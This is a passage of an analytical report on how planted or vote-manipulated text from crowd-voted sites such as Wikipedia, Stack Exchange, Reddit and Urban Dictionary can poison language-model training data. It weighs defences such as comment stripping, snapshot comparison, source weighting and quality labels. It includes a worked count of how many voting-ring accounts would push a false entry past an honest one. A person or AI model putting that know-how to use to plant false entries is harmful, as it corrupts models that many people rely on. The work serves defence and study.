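A classifier trained on hoaxes that people have caught may miss ones that look more like genuine articles. Zhemao, who spent about a decade adding invented Russian history to the Chinese Wikipedia, had old accounts and hundreds of articles that referred to one another. In the Scots Wikipedia, many statements were true and only the language was wrong. A classifier's high success rate on known hoaxes wouldn't show how well it handles cases like these.

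A model developer may not have an author's history and would then have to judge the text itself. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models* (2025) proposes a watermark that relies on this being difficult. Copyright holders would add coherent, plausible passages about an imaginary thing to their text, then later check whether a model has learned about it. Such passages are harder for a developer's filters to find, and an invented dictionary entry written in ordinary prose would be too.

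### Fabricated posts in a public snapshot

Stack Exchange also seems to have added false data to its data dump. Volunteers who keep copies of the dump reported in Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) that the company began doing this with the June 2025 release, either as a watermark or to poison the data. They hadn't found any false data in the December release, and they listed the known kinds so that users could filter them out.

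One volunteer compared complete copies of several small and medium-sized sites and found no changes apart from the added posts, according to comments in *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*. Another pointed out that if the company had altered fewer than 50 existing posts, checking a random sample would probably miss them. For example, if 50 posts in a million are false, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

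A full comparison with an earlier copy detects much more, but it also flags every honest edit. One commenter suggested focusing on posts that nobody had edited, since their text should be identical in both copies. That would expose altered posts, but not a new false post that looks like any other new post.

### Checks on the training text

Graf and colleagues, who estimated that about 0.13% of pages would reach a corpus with a planted comment still in them, propose three checks that a developer could run without knowing who voted:

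- **Separate comments from the main text.** The extraction software could remove comments or put them through stricter filters than the article above them.
- **Flag pages that accept posts from anyone.** The developer could then use less text from pages that don't require an account.
- **Compare copies of a page over time.** New text from users would count as riskier than text that was already there in an earlier crawl.

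Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these. They tested only paraphrasing and the filters that developers already use, including the removal of duplicate documents, which made no difference to the planted comments.

Separating comments from the rest of a page should be practical on ordinary websites. The website software WordPress was behind 85.2% of the pages with comments in one crawl, so a tool that recognised its comment layout would cover most of them. The check would be of little use on a crowd-voted site such as Urban Dictionary, where users write nearly all the text and removing it would leave only a headword and some buttons on each page.

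Flagging open pages has the same weakness, and requiring an account isn't much of a barrier. Stack Overflow requires an account to vote, and its voting rings created more accounts. Flagging would be more useful if it took into account how hard an account was to get, such as whether the account needed an established reputation.

Comparing copies over time suits these sites better. A developer could hold new entries back until they appeared in a later copy, which would give moderators and readers time to remove the bad ones. Treating all new text as risky would flag every new answer on a busy site. The delay would stop most Wikipedia hoaxes, since editors usually flag them quickly. It would miss the few that last for years and do little on a wiki that nobody checks.

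A developer could compare answers' scores between snapshots in the same way, since they should fall if a site cancels a ring's votes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried something similar with users. They examined 100 whose reputation had fallen by more than the average decrease between September and December 2018, and found that only 30% had had votes cancelled. Many of the others had spent points on bounties or received ordinary downvotes. Comparing answers would avoid false alarms from bounties, which don't affect an answer's score, but honest downvotes would still cause some.

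## How much weight should a crowd-voted source get?

The best weight depends on what the model needs to do well. Developers usually choose a weight by training small models on different mixes of text and comparing their scores on standard tests. These tests measure skills such as mathematics and reading, so a weight that produces good scores may still leave the model exposed to planted text. Lowering a site's weight also does little to counter false entries on subjects that few other sites cover.

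### Leaving a source out

IBM gave Urban Dictionary no weight after trying it in Watson, the question-answering computer that beat human opponents on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’* (Lev-Ram, 2013) draws on an interview with Eric Brown, the IBM scientist who led the work. Brown had tried to teach Watson slang from the dictionary, but Watson couldn't tell polite language from profanity, and in one test it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 then built a filter to stop Watson swearing and removed Urban Dictionary from its memory.

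The dictionary may not have been the only cause. Watson had picked up bad habits from Wikipedia too, and Lev-Ram doesn't specify where the swear word came from. Because IBM made both changes, we also don't know whether the filter alone would have been enough. The problem was bad language, so the case isn't evidence about false definitions or manipulated votes.

IBM could delete Urban Dictionary from Watson because Watson searched stored text for its answers. A language model's parameters have no separate part for each site, so a developer normally has to exclude a source before training. Even then, copies remain on other sites, such as the web pages that repeated Urban Dictionary's definition of "Emptybottleaphobia".

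Some developers exclude sites for legal reasons. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that permit reuse. They included Stack Exchange and many wikis but left out a public collection of Hacker News posts because they weren't confident about its licence. They also used two small classifiers to remove toxic text from the sources they kept, which is closer to Watson's swearing filter than to dropping a whole site.

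Models trained on the Common Pile did well on science questions but worse on some tests of common sense than models trained on ordinary web text. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the collection has too little about hobbies and sports and too few personal blogs. Leaving out informal sites may therefore make a model worse at everyday subjects, in addition to the loss of minority speech.

### One trial model for each source

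The largest sources in a collection aren't always the best. In the Common Pile, the second-largest source was patents, which are repetitive and use unusual wording. To compare sources, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on 28 billion tokens from each source large enough to supply them in fewer than four passes. They then set the weights by hand, giving more weight to sources that had produced better models and aiming for at most six passes through any source in a 1-trillion-token training run. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better.

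Some sources were too small for this test, so the researchers assumed they were good and repeated them six times. That may be reasonable for a hand-picked collection, but it would be risky for a wiki that few people check. A developer who applied the same rule to the Scots Wikipedia before 2020 would have trained a model on thousands of articles in false Scots, six times each.

The researchers also trained a model on 2 trillion tokens by going through the same mix about twice, which meant up to 16 passes through some sources. Any planted text in those sources would have been repeated too. Repeated copies had an effect in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, but nobody appears to have tested whether 16 passes over one false entry affect a model as much as one pass over 16 different entries.

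### Predicting the best mix

A source that produces a good model by itself may add little to a mix that already covers the same subjects. The developers of Olmo 3 therefore tested whole mixes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the procedure:

1. Train many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens mixed in different proportions. The rule of thumb is five models for each category of text, so 24 topics would need about 120.
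2. Run every model on a set of test tasks.
3. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the result from the proportions in the mix.
4. Search for the proportions with the best predicted average, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times.

For web pages, the categories were topics such as politics, health and software development. The chosen mix contained much more text about science, mathematics, technology and software than the original pool. Models with 1 billion parameters did as well or better on 41 of the 54 tasks and only slightly worse on the other 13.

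The procedure weighted topics rather than sites, so no one had to choose a weight for Reddit or Stack Overflow. A programming forum would gain from the higher weight for software development even if no one had checked its answers.

The result also depends on the choice of tests. When Ettinger and colleagues put more emphasis on question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced different mixes. They saw the same trade-off in midtraining, a later stage in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The table shows average test scores for three midtraining mixes.

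| Midtraining mix | Multiple choice outside science | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More question answering | 78.1 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| More mathematics, code and reasoning | 69.6 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mix | 77.4 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

None of these tests would reveal that a model had learned to favour one brand of car. In principle, a developer could test for that by planting harmless examples in the trial mixes and measuring their effect. The trial models might be large enough, since even the smallest models in Graf and colleagues' brand experiment, with 65 million parameters, picked up the planted preferences. But what a tiny model learns may be a poor guide to what a large one will do after chatbot training.

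### Seven copies of the best pages

After choosing how much text to take from each topic, the Olmo 3 team had to decide how much should come from each of the topic's 20 quality bands. DCLM included each of its best pages once and dropped the rest, but the Olmo 3 team got better results by repeating the best pages when good text was limited.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pages of equal length and needs 250 pages' worth of text. A simple filter would take the top 250 once. The developer could instead take the top 50 three times and the next 100 once, which also makes 250.

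The Olmo 3 team used a smoother version of this, with a separate curve for each topic that sets how many times to repeat each band. In one example, the curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. The team set seven as the maximum for any band based on experiments.

This makes a site's weight depend heavily on the classifier. If a topic's pages appear once each on average, a site whose pages are all in the top band could have a source weight of 7 within that topic, and a site whose pages are all in the bottom 40% would have 0. That favours question-and-answer sites, which resemble the classifier's good examples.

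A planted comment's chance of survival doesn't fully describe its effect. Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13% counts each surviving page once, but a comment on a page in the top band could appear in the training text seven times.

### Does more Wikipedia and Stack Exchange help?

Many developers have added separate copies of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange to their web text, assuming that these sites are better than the average page. DCLM's developers tested this with models of about 1 billion parameters. With each of four collections of web pages, they trained some models on the pages alone and others on a mix of 67% web pages and 33% text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and GitHub. They compared the models on CORE, DCLM's main measure, where higher is better.

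| Web pages | Web pages only | With added sources | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM's filtered pages | 31.1 | 29.5 | −1.6 |

The added sources helped the three weaker collections, and the weakest gained most. They made the best collection worse, probably because they replaced a third of its text with text less useful for these tests. DCLM's filter had already selected many pages from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, so some of the added text may also have repeated text already in the collection.

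The test doesn't show whether Stack Exchange or Wikipedia was useful by itself, because DCLM's developers added all the sources together. They also didn't measure how much scores varied between repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The result is still a good reason not to give these sites extra weight just because of their reputation. Specialist text can be worth adding for other purposes, and the developers added code and mathematics when they trained their large final model.

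### Reddit posts turned into quiz questions

Developers can also give a site extra weight by having a model rewrite its text. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues chose subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini turn pairs of posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the midtraining text.

To check whether the Reddit questions were worth including, the team trained a model further on 10 billion tokens, half from those questions and half from web pages. It scored 3 points higher on MMLU than a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. Part of the gain may have come from the format, because the Reddit questions and MMLU are both multiple-choice.

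Rewriting could make a false comment more convincing. Unless GPT-4o-mini detected the mistake, the false claim could be marked as the correct answer to a quiz question, without any of the replies that objected to it. Fluent false claims often survived when Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase web pages.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) cut the Reddit questions from 8.96% to 3.30% of their version of the Olmo 3 midtraining collection. They planned to label text by quality and thought that quality ratings were less reliable for varied sources such as Reddit than for mathematics and code. They cut general web pages by about the same proportion, from 21.46% to 7.50%, and did not give manipulation as a reason.

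Cui and colleagues used the new proportions for all the training methods they compared, so the change isn't evidence that less Reddit text produces a better model. The row labelled "stack-exchange" in their table stays at about 10%, but it is probably mislabelled, so it is weak evidence that they trusted that site more. The Olmo 3 team's table for this collection lists no Stack Exchange text, but lists Stack-Edu, a collection of code from GitHub, at 10.0%.

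### What a weight does to planted text

Lowering a site's weight helps most when other sites have accurate text on the same subject. Suppose a crowd-voted site has ten accurate entries and ten false ones about a software library. The table shows what share of the text about the library would be false if other sites had either no pages about it or 40 accurate pages of similar length. It assumes the model sees each of those other pages once.

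| Weight of the voted site | False share with 40 pages elsewhere | False share with none elsewhere |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | No text |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 7 | 39% | 50% |

When the site is the only source, changing its weight affects accurate and false entries equally. A lower weight could keep the model from learning the false entries, but the model would then probably learn little from the accurate ones either. This is a particular problem for slang, because Urban Dictionary may be the only place that explains a word.

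Training on a newer copy of the site can sometimes work better than giving the site a lower weight. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 but used a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023. Editors will have deleted some hoaxes in between, and a newer snapshot would leave those out while keeping the rest of Wikipedia at full weight.

### Weighting entries by their votes

A developer could use votes to judge which of a site's entries are good enough to keep or repeat. Votes can affect the training text even if the developer doesn't deliberately use them. For example, Kandpal and colleagues kept Stack Exchange answers in the site's order, which depends largely on votes.

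The simplest measure is the share of votes that are upvotes, but an entry with one upvote and no downvotes gets a perfect 100%. A common correction is the Wilson lower bound, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. It treats the votes as a random sample of what all users think and gives a cautious estimate of the share who would upvote the entry:

lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

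Here p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The bound is far below the observed share when there are few votes and moves closer to it as votes accumulate.

An honest entry with 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes has a p of 0.9 and an n of 100, so its bound is (0.9 + 0.019 − 0.062) / 1.038, or 0.826. For an entry with no downvotes, the formula simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). A voting ring's entry with 10 upvotes and no downvotes gets 10 / 13.84, or 0.722, and ranks below the honest one.

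The ring can catch up by adding votes. The table shows how many accounts the ring would need to put its entry above the honest one under three ranking rules, if nobody outside the ring votes on its entry.

| Ranking rule | Accounts that only upvote | Accounts that also downvote the honest entry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of upvotes | 1 | 1 |
| Wilson lower bound | 19 | 11 |
| Score (upvotes minus downvotes) | 81 | 41 |

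The Wilson bound makes cheating much harder than ranking by share does, but easier here than the ordinary score does. Most crowd-voted sites already use that score in some form. A developer who switched from scores to the Wilson bound to guard against voting rings could make the problem worse.

The bound has the advantage of depending less than the score does on how many people saw an entry. If two definitions each have 60% upvotes, but one has 100 votes and the other has 1,000, their bounds are 0.50 and 0.57, while their scores (upvotes minus downvotes) are 20 and 200.

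Honest downvotes make the ring's job harder. If five people outside the ring downvote its entry, it needs 58 upvotes instead of 19 to pass the honest entry's score of 0.826. This protection works only if people see the entry and recognise that it is wrong, which is less likely for an obscure word.

A strict cut-off would also remove many good new entries. Even an entry with no downvotes needs at least 16 upvotes to reach a bound of 0.8. New slang would often miss the cut-off, and it is one of the main reasons to use a slang dictionary.

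The formula also needs separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. Stack Exchange's public data includes both, but a Reddit score doesn't show them. A score of 80 could come from 80 upvotes and no downvotes, which gives a bound of 0.95, or from 580 upvotes and 500 downvotes, which gives 0.51.

Even with both counts, the formula assumes that each vote is an independent opinion. Ten accounts run by one person break that assumption completely, and honest voters who follow earlier votes break it to some extent. A site could remove suspicious votes before calculating the bound, but a developer usually can't identify them.

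### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep doubtful text and put a label in front of it, such as the name of the site. The model then learns what kind of text usually follows each label. Later, the developer can put a reliable source's label before a question to make the answer more like text from that source.

Cui and colleagues tested a similar idea, using labels for quality rather than for sites. They had a language model rate each document from 1 to 5 on writing, expertise, educational value, factual detail and accuracy, and efficiency, then give it an overall rating. They turned the overall rating into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label at the start of the document.

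In one experiment, a model with 7.5 billion parameters, already trained on 95 billion tokens, was trained on about 106 billion more. Only two collections of mathematics and code, about 22% of the new text, were labelled. The table shows the average over eight tests.

| Training | Label added to the test questions | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Without labels | None | 46.8 |
| With labels | None | 46.8 |
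| With labels | Low | 46.6 |
| With labels | Medium-low | 50.4 |
| With labels | Medium | 52.2 |
| With labels | Medium-high | 53.1 |
| With labels | High | 51.7 |

Training with labels made no difference to the average score unless the researchers also put a label in the test questions. The same model then scored 6.5 points higher with "medium-high" than with "low", which is good evidence that it had learned to connect the labels with different kinds of text. The 6.3-point gain over ordinary training is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best label after seeing the test results.

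In another experiment, the researchers compared labelling with filtering. They trained models on mathematical text from only the top quality level, the top two or the top three, with labels in every case. Including the lower levels improved the results, while models trained only on the top level eventually got worse as training repeated the same text. Labelling weaker text may therefore be better than discarding it, at least when a developer has little good text. But the experiment doesn't show that keeping deliberate falsehoods is safe, because the text was an existing mathematics collection that a language model had rewritten, and a low rating could simply mean that an explanation was basic.

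Labels can also bring out unwanted habits in a model. On a programming test, adding the "high" label lowered the score from 49.6 to 21.8. The model gave its functions longer, more descriptive names, which didn't match the names the test required. When the researchers supplied the right name, the same label raised the score from 52.1 to 59.4. A Stack Overflow label might likewise encourage the short, incomplete code common there, along with the site's more useful advice.

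### When the trusted site is the one attacked

A site label can reflect only how reliable the site usually is. Suppose one site is right about 98% of obscure facts and another about 60%. If the two contradict each other and exactly one is right, the chance that it is the first site is:

(0.98 × 0.40) / (0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 97%

That estimate would be sensible for an ordinary disagreement, but badly wrong if someone had planted a false entry on the first site because people trust it. A model that used site labels well would then be more likely to treat the false entry as true than a model without labels, so the labels would make trusted sites more attractive targets.

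This can happen without a deliberate attack on a site. Zhemao's invented Russian history was on Wikipedia and would have had the same label as the genuine articles. It might have done well under a quality label too, because Cui and colleagues instructed their rating model to reward precise, specialised facts as well as accuracy. An article that gives the number of slaves at a medieval silver mine is precise, and a model that reads only the article may have no way to tell that the mine never existed.

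Labels for individual entries could help more than labels for whole sites. A label showing how long an entry had been online, or whether its author had an established account, could distinguish a newly planted entry from an old one on the same site. Urban Dictionary already offers buyers the author and date of each definition, so a developer could make some of these labels from its data. These labels would do little against a hoaxer as patient as Zhemao.

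Labeling an entry as false isn't a reliable solution either. *Believe It or Not* found that such labels do little to stop models from treating plausible claims as true. When a developer knows that an entry is false, removing it is therefore safer than keeping it with a warning.
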